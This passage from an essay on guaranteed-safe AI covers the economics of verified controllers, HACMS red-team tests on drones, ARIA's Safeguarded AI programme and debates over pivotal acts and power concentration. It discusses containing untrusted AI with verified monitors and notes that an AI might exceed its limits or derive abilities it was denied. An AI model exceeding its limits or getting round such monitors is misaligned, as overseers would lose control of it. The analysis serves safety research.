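Railways, airlines and power companies already have to show that their equipment is safe, so a safe-by-design AI system could find customers among them without a new law. Where they don't trust mainstream AI, the safe-by-design system would compete mainly with the methods their engineers use now.

### When lost efficiency pays for itself

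Suppose a grid operator spends £1 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. An ordinary AI controller would save 3 per cent of this, but each year it would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a blackout that costs £2 billion. A verified controller is more cautious and saves only 2 per cent, but the chance of a blackout stays at its present 0.2 per cent. (All these figures are illustrative.)

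| Controller | Yearly saving | Chance of blackout per year | Expected blackout cost | Net gain over present method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present method | £0 | 0.2% | £4 million | £0 |
| Ordinary AI | £30 million | 2% | £40 million | −£6 million |
| Verified AI | £20 million | 0.2% | £4 million | £20 million |

The verified controller saves a third less than the other AI system, but it is the only one of the two worth installing. If its world model and proofs cost £50 million, they would pay for themselves in two and a half years.

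In general, call the yearly saving that the verified controller gives up c, the yearly chances of failure p_M for the mainstream system and p_V for the verified one, and the cost of a failure L. The verified controller is the better of the two if

c ≤ (p_M − p_V)L

Here the left side is £10 million and the right side is £36 million. In an office where the worst likely mistake costs £100,000, the same reduction in risk would be worth only £1,800 a year.

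The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. If the world model left something out and the true chance of a blackout were 1.2 per cent, the operator would still be no worse off than with its present method.

But the verified controller would lose its advantage if developers reduced the ordinary controller's risk to below 0.7 per cent. The operator may also bear only part of the cost of a blackout, because much of it falls on homes and businesses. If the operator pays a quarter of the cost, the ordinary controller is worth £21 million a year to it and the verified one only £20 million. A regulator would then have to make the operator pay more, or require the verified controller.

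### Problems that suit a guarantee

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted a first application in a field where unreliability is holding AI back, and he set three further conditions. Scientists should already understand the problem, so that the difficulty comes from the number of parts involved. Small disturbances should not make the outcome unpredictable. The problem should also come in many sizes, from trivial to impractical today, so that a team can start small and find out how large a problem its methods can handle. Grid balancing meets all these conditions, but contract negotiation is not well enough understood, and small disturbances can make its outcome unpredictable.

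Existing certification rules reduce the penalty further, because developers already have to pay for evidence of safety. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note that DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, dramatically increases development costs. They suggest that putting some of that effort into proofs might improve quality and perhaps even save money.

### Driverless trains and aircraft software

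Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its developer, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software using the *B method*. Engineers begin with a mathematical specification, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then turn it into a program in small steps, each of which generates statements they have to prove.

According to Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, line 14 needed 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92 per cent of the proofs, and people spent about seven person-months on the rest. The developers skipped unit tests, which check each small part of a program separately, and reported no errors in the proved software during later testing or early service.

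The same approach took less work the second time. The software for a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, which opened in 2007, was nearly twice as long as the first train's, but the manual proofs took less than five person-months. This supports the argument that reusing proof tools and specifications reduces the work of verification, at least when companies keep building the same kind of system. Neither train depends on AI, though, and the proofs cover the software but not the brakes or sensors.

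Aircraft developers also use proofs. In 2003, a tool called Astrée proved in less than an hour and a half that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. Since 2011, a supplement to DO-178 has set out how developers can use proofs in place of some tests.

CompCert, the verified compiler described earlier, can make aircraft software faster. Fisher and colleagues report that its programs run 12 per cent slower than those from GCC, a popular compiler, at GCC's second level of optimisation. But developers of flight-control software often turn optimisation off so that inspectors can match the machine code to the source code. CompCert's programs run about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised ones, so for these developers the safety penalty is negative. In 2017, aviation regulators had not yet accepted CompCert, but people were working to get it accepted.

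CompCert has also held up well in testing. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 faults, including some in CompCert, but CompCert's were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The researchers tested the verified part for about six years of processor time without getting it to produce wrong code.

### Neural controllers with a monitor and a backup

Engineers can use an unverified neural network in such a system if they verify the monitor and the simpler backup controller around it, as in the grid example.

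The loss in performance depends on how often the backup takes over. If the backup performs 20 per cent worse than the network and runs the system 1 per cent of the time, the overall loss is only 0.2 per cent. If it runs the system half the time, the loss is 10 per cent, and the owner may have little reason to pay for the network.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement in its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the neural network. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The computer acts only at the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

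Arrangements that include a neural network are still mostly experimental. In 2020, for example, researchers from Collins Aerospace, Boeing and other organisations described a monitor for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

### What HACMS verified

The best test of verified software against determined attackers is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017 and Kathleen Fisher initially led. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. They developed their methods on the quadcopter, whose code was public, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

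The quadcopter's original software was a single block, so an attacker who got into any part of it could control everything. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors.

Fisher and colleagues describe three properties that the team proved for the whole quadcopter. Its software was memory-safe, it ignored any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender, and any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The proofs left out a great deal. They did not rule out radio jamming, for example, or show that the quadcopter flew well.

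In the second phase, the researchers added a camera program running on ordinary, unverified Linux, because few manufacturers can replace all their software. The verified seL4 kernel kept the camera program separate from the code that communicated with the ground and directed the flight. In the third phase, they added a *geofence*, which overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. They proved that the helicopter's geofence worked correctly, making it the kind of simple verified monitor a neural controller would need.

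### How attackers tested it

DARPA hired professional hackers, called the Red Team, who could read all the source code and design documents. They had six weeks for most of the tests.

| Test | What the attackers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code and documents | They found serious flaws in every vehicle |
| Quadcopter, first phase | The same, attacking by radio | They could not break in |
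| Quadcopter and helicopter, second phase | Also full control of the camera's Linux system | They could disrupt the camera but not the flight |
| Helicopter, third phase | Malicious software installed by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | The helicopter stayed in its permitted area |

Before the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter, the Red Team connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over. The team soon controlled the flight computer on Boeing's original helicopter as well, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was secure.

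In the second phase, the team attacked the rebuilt quadcopter from inside while it was flying. They destroyed the camera program, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working. DARPA then repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard. The attack failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

Six weeks without a successful attack is better evidence of security here than it would normally be, because the Red Team had found serious flaws in the original vehicles in the same amount of time. Hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, later failed to break into the quadcopter too. But the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the human hackers of the 2010s were much slower at finding flaws than today's AI models. A better attacker can't invalidate a correct proof but is more likely to find something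 the proof left out.

The camera test is encouraging for AI safety because the attackers had full control of an untrusted program and still couldn't affect the flight. A dangerous AI might be contained in the same way if its owner needed it only for a separate task. But if the AI had to fly the helicopter, isolation would not be enough, because its commands would have to reach the motors. Only something like the geofence could limit it, and only in ways people had specified.

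### How far the methods spread

DARPA has since applied the tools to other military systems, including satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher and colleagues had also hoped that military agencies would require proofs in new contracts, so that companies would learn the methods and then use them in civilian products such as pacemakers.

Congress responded more cautiously. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher says the project's success led to a clause in a defence law that directed the Pentagon to study such methods. The clause did not require anyone to use them.

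Adoption remained limited. Richards, who worked on the programme at DARPA, explains that companies need a clearly measurable return before they adopt a new design technology. In the defence industry, formal methods had succeeded mostly in niches where they made one task more efficient, such as generating test cases. A company can measure the hours it saves on writing tests much more easily than the value of preventing attacks.

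There were other obstacles. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study's estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They also point out that software companies generally did not have to pay for the damage their bugs caused, so they had little reason to pay for proofs.

*DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that in June 2025, about eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA brought together more than 300 people to try to start widespread adoption. MeriTalk quotes a DARPA manager who called the Pentagon's "patch-and-pray approach" to software unacceptable. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says many of the tools have moved to the armed services but broad adoption is still needed. Outside defence, *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) names Amazon Web Services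 and MongoDB as rare examples of technology companies that actively use verification.

HACMS showed that verified software could resist attack in a real aircraft, but it gave buyers little reason to pay for such software. Developers of driverless trains had a stronger reason, because they needed a safety authority's approval to carry passengers.

### The three doubts ARIA set out to answer

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tried to do for AI controllers what HACMS had done for ordinary software. It had £59 million and planned a demonstration to address each of three doubts about guaranteed-safe AI.

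The first doubt was that nobody can specify safety in the real world. Dalrymple proposed a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to model the systems they study, such as power grids and epidemics. The models would also have to work together because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

The second doubt was that certified AI could not compete. To answer it, a team would train a controller for a complex system and prove limits on its risk. In simulation, the controller would have to outperform uncertified ones and cope better with unexpected events.

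The third was that nobody would use certified AI even if it worked. Only an organisation running such a system in production could answer this. Dalrymple wanted the final demonstration to be in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

The programme began work on applications early because people who commented on the first version of the thesis worried about whether anyone could use the results. By April 2025, it had nine teams preparing for uses in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). To address the second doubt, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA's *Funded projects* says it would first pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

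### How the programme changed course

ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025, close to the deadline for proposals. In ARIA's published interview about the decision, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He thought mainstream models were likely to make the strand's work unnecessary, so he would probably not select any of the teams. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked about stopping the strand immediately.

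ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI controllers in physical systems, such as grids and supply chains. ARIA said it had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than offering a general chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false.

Nora Ammann, the new director, published a new thesis in May 2026. She turned the programme towards *societal resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now use AI to help people prove that important software and hardware are secure. It would begin with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems as the tools improved.

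### Results so far

| Doubt | Planned demonstration | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify safety | A modelling tool for experts in other fields | Fully funded and still in development |
| Certified AI cannot compete | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled this strand |
| Nobody would use it | A production system in critical infrastructure | ARIA dropped the second round and is funding cybersecurity instead |

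None of the three doubts has a full answer yet. ARIA says it cancelled the work because mainstream AI advanced so quickly, not because certified controllers failed, so the cancellations are not evidence that such controllers perform badly. But they show that a long programme can lose its purpose before it finishes. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and was due to run until the end of 2027, and ARIA abandoned its machine-learning strand before the halfway point.

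Of the application teams whose progress ARIA has reported, the one working on pharmaceutical supply chains has got the furthest. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA has not reported a production deployment.

The cybersecurity work is more recent. In a May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA offered £20 million for production-quality software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. It has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

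Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent Red Team attacks it for one week, and they spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. HACMS gave its attackers six weeks, but these attackers can use AI and follow the work as it develops. The call's ultimate test of success for the programme is adoption by infrastructure operators. The projects are due to finish in November 2027, so it is too early to judge them by that test.

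### What a demonstration can change

A demonstration in one industry could affect others by making strict rules easier to defend, as Honda's engine did for the exhaust limits of the 1970s. If one country's grid ran safely under a gatekeeper for several years, a regulator elsewhere could cite it when a supplier claimed a guarantee was impossible. The public might also ask why other critical services lacked the same protection. In a thesis, Ammann calls this influence "discursive impact" and expects it to build slowly but last.

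HACMS is a good test of this argument because its results were clear and easy to explain. It influenced research funders. ARIA cites it as the main evidence that its plans are feasible, and Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive. It had much less effect on rules and buyers. Congress asked for a study, but after almost a decade formal methods "haven't become industry standard", as Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

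A demonstration of danger had faster results. In 2015, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep while a reporter was driving it on a highway and disabled its transmission. The attack led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. HACMS researchers already had a quadcopter that the Red Team couldn't break into, and they were working on cars too, but no regulator made carmakers adopt their methods.

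As with train control, a finished solution probably has the most influence just after an accident. By itself, a successful demonstration shows that something is possible, but not that it is affordable. ARIA's projects could do more than HACMS if they show that AI has made proofs cheap.

A demonstration also supports rules only for similar systems. A verified grid controller would be a good argument for requiring verified controllers in other grids, and perhaps in water plants. It would not show that anyone could write a safety specification for a general chatbot, so a chatbot developer could reasonably reply that its product is different. Such a demonstration is therefore a weak basis for Dalrymple's original hope of persuading rival developers and governments to wait for guaranteed-safe AI.

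### Unsafe AI would still run elsewhere

A verified controller can keep a power grid from causing its own blackout, but it doesn't stop somebody else from using a mainstream AI to attack the grid. ARIA's change of course reflects this problem. Once anyone can get a dangerous model, a safer way to use AI protects only the people who choose it and those who depend on them.

Supporters of resilience reply that people can limit the damage unsafe AI does by making its targets harder to attack. ARIA's call argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. An attack over a network has to make a program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can prove that the program never does anything unintended, even a superhuman attacker has no flaw to exploit.

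Finding and repairing flaws one at a time gives defenders no such advantage. Ammann mentions a flaw that an Anthropic model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after experts had missed it for 27 years. Better models help both sides find such flaws, but defenders also have to test and install each repair, often on old equipment they can't easily turn off. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

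A utility that secures its own software gets much of the benefit even if no other utility does the same, unlike an AI developer that switches to a safe design alone. The utility may also be able to keep its old equipment, because Dalrymple's verified firewall would sit between that equipment and the internet, much as HACMS protected a helicopter without rewriting its camera software. Proving ten million lines of critical software would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, at the $100 to $200 a line estimated earlier for repeating seL4's proof with AI. A large country could afford that, though old code not written with proofs in mind could cost more.

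But the argument covers only some attacks. A firewall that accepts messages only from authorised senders will accept one from an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. ARIA's call excludes deception of employees, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of hardware. It estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proofs could prevent. Even perfect software would therefore leave most of that cost in place, and some attackers would switch to the remaining methods. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that more advanced AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

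Some of the worst dangers from unsafe AI don't involve computer networks. Verified software in a water plant would not protect anyone from a virus designed with an AI's help. Biological threats need separate defences, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. If cyberattacks made up 40 per cent of the total risk from unsafe AI, and verified infrastructure prevented a third of that, the total risk would fall by only about 13 per cent.

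## Using a safe but weaker system to stabilise the world

Verified grids and secure software protect targets, but they don't stop people from building and releasing unsafe AI. A government or coalition might instead use a safe system to stop them, even if the system had no commercial customers. It could be slow, expensive and useless for most office work, as long as it could do one job that ended the acute risk period.

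### One job instead of a market

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes an AI that pursues long-term goals by itself from a *task-directed AI*, which carries out limited orders. A task-directed AI might be easier to make safe, because it can ask its users what they meant and nobody has to write down everything people value before it starts work. In *Limited AGI*, he adds that an AI with limited tasks may need only limited powers.

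To end the acute risk period, the task has to be a *pivotal act*, which Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes as a large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks the real task would take nearly as much power. MIRI therefore recommended building "systems with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period". *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects some readers' impression that this meant doing the bare minimum of alignment work.

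Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world completely. A project with such a lead could carry out a pivotal act even if everyone else objected. A much smaller lead might be enough if other governments helped.

In Dalrymple's plan, players would agree to use powerful AI only with guarantees. They would eventually use the guaranteed systems to defend humanity against rogue AIs, until it was safe to release superhuman AI without restrictions. The plan depends on getting the agreement first, because a lone safe player in his game is very unlikely to beat a mainstream rival.

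For any of these plans to work, five things have to be true:

1. The safe system arrives before unsafe rivals can do irreversible harm.
2. It is strong enough for the job.
3. Its holder uses it for that job.
4. Other powers accept this or cannot prevent it.
5. The effect lasts.

If each were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the plan would have a 17 per cent chance of working. At 90 per cent each, it would have a 59 per cent chance.

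### Arriving in time

*AGI Ruin* suggests that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. A moonshot that finishes three years behind the leader would be too late to act within those two years.

The leading developers could hold back while the moonshot catches up. Yudkowsky replies that this only delays the danger, since weaker groups will eventually be able to build what the leaders held back from building. But a delay could be enough if the moonshot system is nearly finished. A gatekeeper also has a head start on an emulation, because its builders can put it around the best existing model instead of waiting for a new kind of mind.

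The time available also depends on how dangerous the first unsafe systems are. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to kill everyone. If early failures are instead bad but survivable, a safe system that arrives after some of them could still be decisive, and governments would be more willing to use it.

### Is a weak system strong enough?

According to *AGI Ruin*, "There are no pivotal weak acts." Stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, so an AI that could do it would be too powerful for weakness to make it safe. If a weak AI were enough, people could probably already do the job without it.

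MIRI's researchers have discussed the extreme example of an AI that can only report whether a mathematical statement chosen in advance is provable. People would check its proof by machine and then delete the proof. This AI would be very safe and very useful to mathematicians, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. A moonshot could likewise produce a safe system that is more useful than this one but still can't save the world.

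Limiting a stronger AI to one job is also difficult. Yudkowsky warns that an AI can often derive abilities in one field from more general abilities. For example, if its developers left chemistry out of its training, it might work out chemistry from physics. More resources and intelligence also help with almost any task, so an AI would have reasons to exceed its limits unless its designers removed all of them.

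A system built by a successful moonshot might not need to be weak to be safe, because its safety would come from its design. *AGI Ruin* accepts that such a system is possible in principle, but compares it to a nuclear reactor core that melts down unless its designers have got everything right. Safety guarantees work best in narrow, well-understood fields, and disabling the world's dangerous AI projects is neither narrow nor well understood. The operators also couldn't practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

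A safe but weaker AI doesn't have to stabilise the world alone, because technical and political power can partly replace each other. A single person with an all-powerful aligned AI would need no allies, while a united world government could shut down AI projects using hardly any AI. A safe but weaker system falls between these cases, and the weaker it is, the more help its holder needs from other governments. Yudkowsky claims that people would already have done the job if they could, but this assumes that they also want to. Their willingness can change within weeks, as it did after the Chatsworth train crash.

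### Four candidate jobs

| Job | What the AI has to do | Can people specify success? | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing software | Write and prove code, which existing models partly do | Mostly | Biological weapons and the deception of employees |
| Checking a treaty | Recognise forbidden training from data-centre records | Partly | Finding hidden sites and punishing violators |
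| Speeding up safety research | Find original results that people can check | For a proof, but not for whether it matters | Getting developers to use the results |
| Advising governments | Predict how rivals and voters will react | Hardly at all | Nearly everything, since leaders can ignore advice |

Securing software is the least demanding task for the AI, but the previous section's estimate of 13 per cent suggests that this alone would remove only a small part of the total risk.

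Guaranteed-safe AI could be well suited to checking compliance with a treaty. Rival governments don't want inspectors to read their companies' secrets, but they might accept an AI that reads the records inside a sealed computer and reports only whether the data centre broke the rules, provided each side could verify the program for itself. The program would also need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose it examines 10,000 large training runs a year, one of which breaks the treaty, and it catches 90 per cent of violations. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legal runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Governments would soon ignore it. If it wrongly flags only one legal run in 10,000, nearly half of its alarms will be real.

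The program still couldn't inspect undeclared data centres. Finding those would require spies, satellites and chip records, and mainstream AI might be better at analysing the information they provided.

A safe system's usefulness for safety research depends on its speed relative to mainstream AI. Suppose that without AI's help, solving alignment and building dangerous AI would each take ten years. If the safe system doubled the speed of safety research, alignment would be solved in five years. But if mainstream AI made AI development five times as fast, dangerous AI would be built in two. The safe system would then need a head start, or an agreement to keep the faster AI out of AI development.

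Advice could matter most, because a good adviser might help governments reach the agreement. But nobody can write a formal specification for good political advice, and Kokotajlo suspected that an AI designed to avoid large effects would be bad at giving it. Formal guarantees therefore seem to fit the jobs least likely to be decisive by themselves.

### Scientist AI and cognitive emulation

Two research groups have proposed AI systems that could do research and give advice without anyone having to prove each answer safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world but does not act in it. One part produces theories that could account for the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty. If two theories fit the evidence equally well but only one implies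 that a drug is safe, the system should report that it is uncertain whether the drug is safe instead of choosing the answer its user would like.

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm. This resembles a gatekeeper, but it relies on an estimate instead of a proof, so it could cover actions that nobody can specify formally. Its users would have to trust the estimate, though.

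A system that only answers questions could still become part of a system that acts. Its owner could ask which step would best achieve a goal, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. Scientist AI would not have this goal itself, which removes one danger, but its design does little to stop the owner from pursuing the goal this way.

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million to develop the idea. That would buy roughly 900 H100s, whereas 30,000 running for three months could train a model covered by California's law. LawZero could start from somebody else's model, but it would then have to show that the result had not kept the original's tendencies.

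*Cognitive emulation* is a 2023 proposal by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture. It aims to build AI from parts that reason in ways people can follow and have abilities whose limits people can predict. Despite the name, it does not involve scanning brains. A system for accounting would do the accounts in steps an accountant recognises, and would not turn out to be good at designing viruses. People could then use many such systems for science and engineering without creating anything much smarter than themselves. In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap that began with better tools for programming with AI.

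Neither organisation appears to have shown a system that does any of the four jobs better than a mainstream model. Cognitive emulation also has a built-in difficulty, because much of a frontier model's ability comes from reasoning that nobody can follow. The system may be too weak if the designers leave that reasoning out, but they lose the predictable limits if they keep it inside some of the parts.

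### Would the holder use it as planned?

A guarantee that an AI follows its specification doesn't stop its owner from changing the specification. A task-directed AI is particularly tempting to misuse, because every new order is another chance to do so. A government that obtained one to police dangerous AI might use it on its political opponents or to win a war.

Dalrymple expected the machine-learning part of his programme to make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. He therefore wanted an organisation to do the work in secret. A diverse board would decide what to release, and the board's only duty would be to ensure that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing an organisation, so nobody has tested the arrangement.

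The holder might also do nothing. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States was not willing to use force to keep its monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. An AI might offer less bloody options than the atomic bomb did, but the case shows that a country can have a temporary advantage and find no acceptable way to make it last.

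### Critch's case against acting alone

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that an AI company shouldn't even plan to shut down its rivals by force, whether by hacking their computers, destroying their chips or threatening them. The company would have to hire people willing to do such things, so other organisations would distrust it, and as it grew, its own employees would distrust one another. People who left would tell others about the plan, so rivals would fear for their safety and race harder. Once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

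Critch agrees that building the first safe AI is not enough if the world then lets somebody else build an unsafe one, but he doesn't think the company with the safe AI has to do the stopping. Before the company gets that far, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those people can then help to regulate AI.

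He also thinks humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, perhaps devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse. But he wants this to happen through a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each do part of the work, rather than one group trying to change the whole world at once. Some might design the devices, states could install them on their own territory, and companies could make the internet more secure.

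Yudkowsky replied that this plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to run the devices, monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Other critics added that each extra step or participant adds a way for the plan to fail, and that delay would do the most harm to the most careful developers because they are probably already behind.

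These replies are strongest if somebody has an AI that could do the whole job within months, which the holder of a safe but weaker system does not have. That holder would face the hostility Critch describes without being able to overcome it, so a pivotal process is its only realistic option. A treaty would still have to resolve Yudkowsky's questions about monitoring and enforcement.

### What if nobody has to be stopped?

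*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out an idea that might make pivotal acts unnecessary. Mathematicians can prove that the second player in some board games has no winning strategy, because the first player could steal it. Christiano's similar assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. If people with aligned AI started with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they could expect to keep roughly 90 per cent of the influence, and they could let the unaligned AIs have the rest.

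The assumption holds only if aligned AI is about as capable as its rivals. A safety penalty that slows growth would gradually undermine it. Suppose the people with safe AI increase their resources by half each year, while the unaligned AIs double theirs. If the safe side started with 90 per cent of all resources and the unaligned AIs with 10 per cent, the safe side would fall behind in less than eight years.

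Copying a strategy is also no defence against some attacks. If an unaligned AI releases a deadly virus, people gain nothing by releasing another.

In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai raised the further objection that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will lose to an AI that plans far ahead. Christiano answered that the relevant wish is closer to asking the AI to acquire influence that the user can later direct than to asking it to start a car company. That helps if users ask for it, but he accepted that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

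Dai also pointed out that if the assumption fails, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate. So a safety penalty large enough to make aligned AI uncompetitive is also a reason to want some form of stabilisation.

### Building emulations during a halt

Governments might stop AI development long enough for people to finish a safe system. The sceptical memo on emulation considers a case where AI has become capable enough to help develop emulations, governments agree to stop there, and the emulations take another year to build. It asks how much difference earlier funding could make in that case.

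Suppose that in any month the halt has the same small chance, h, of collapsing. The chance that it lasts t months is e^(−ht). If emulations take T months to build, finishing them Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months. For a small Δ, the chance of this is about

hΔ × e^(−hT)

A larger h makes a collapse in that short period more likely, but also makes it less likely that the halt gets that far. The two effects balance when h = 1/T, meaning that the average halt lasts as long as the build. The gain is then at its largest:

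Δ/(eT)

The memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million before the halt would save about 0.3 months. For a 12-month build, the gain is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points.

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points |
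| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 points |

The 0.3 months is a guess. The memo assumes that if the halt came in ten years, the whole field would have spent about $600 million by then, and that all this work would save two months, because more capable AI would redo most of it. The extra $100 million would be about a seventh of the total, so it would account for about 0.3 of those two months.

The memo then gives a 1 per cent chance that governments agree to a halt and emulations turn out to be useful. It assumes that the gain is a typical 0.3 percentage points rather than the maximum, and that having emulations in time would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million for $100 million.

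The formula also assumes that the halt and the build begin together, that the build takes a known time, and that emulations are useful as soon as they exist. Its most important assumption is that the risk of the halt collapsing stays constant. If a treaty were certain to expire after 12 months, and the build were equally likely to take any time between six and 18 months, saving 0.3 months would raise the chance of finishing in time by 2.5 percentage points. The formula also understates the value of large savings. Cutting the build from 12 months to six could raise that chance by up to 25 points, so research that might remove a whole stage of the work looks like a better investment than general funding.

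The length of the halt matters more than any of this. The halt would have to last about four and a half years on average for a one-year build to have an 80 per cent chance of finishing before it ended. By the same arithmetic, if guaranteed-safe AI needed five more years and the average halt lasted one year, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being ready in time.

It is also unclear what the emulations would add. Yudkowsky's circle has imagined fifty researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, who would do 500,000 years of thinking in one year. At the fivefold speed that the memo considers feasible, they would do 250 years of thinking, which living researchers could do for far less money. A halt long enough to build emulations would already have stabilised the world for that time. The emulations would be useful mainly if governments insisted on having human minds in charge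 when they ended the halt.

### Legitimacy and the concentration of power

A system that can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI gives its controllers power over everyone else. Even if it works perfectly, most people will not have agreed to it, and they may have no way to remove those controllers.

This cost can outweigh the benefit. Let r be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, d the chance that the controllers set up a lasting tyranny, and b how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe. Stabilisation is worth attempting only if

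r > d × b

Suppose d is 10 per cent and a tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, so the right side is five percentage points. Stabilisation is then clearly worth attempting if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 10, but not if it cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 1. Dalrymple's own estimate of the risk has fallen from above 50 per cent to below 5, so by his reckoning the case for drastic action is now much weaker.

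His thesis also proposed making safe AI more legitimate by paying social scientists to develop ways for the people affected to decide together which risks were acceptable and whether each new system should go into use. The promise to share benefits that his game relies on would also give other countries a reason to accept the plan, but only if they believed the holder would keep that promise after winning.

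A coalition could divide control of the system between its members. If each of five governments were 90 per cent likely to approve a justified order in time, a coalition that needed all five approvals would act in only 59 per cent of emergencies. One that needed four would act in 92 per cent. Under the four-approval rule, an abusive order that each government had a 10 per cent chance of supporting would pass about once in 2,000 attempts, compared with one in ten for a government acting alone. These figures assume that the governments decide independently, which close allies would not. Countries outside the coalition would still have no vote.
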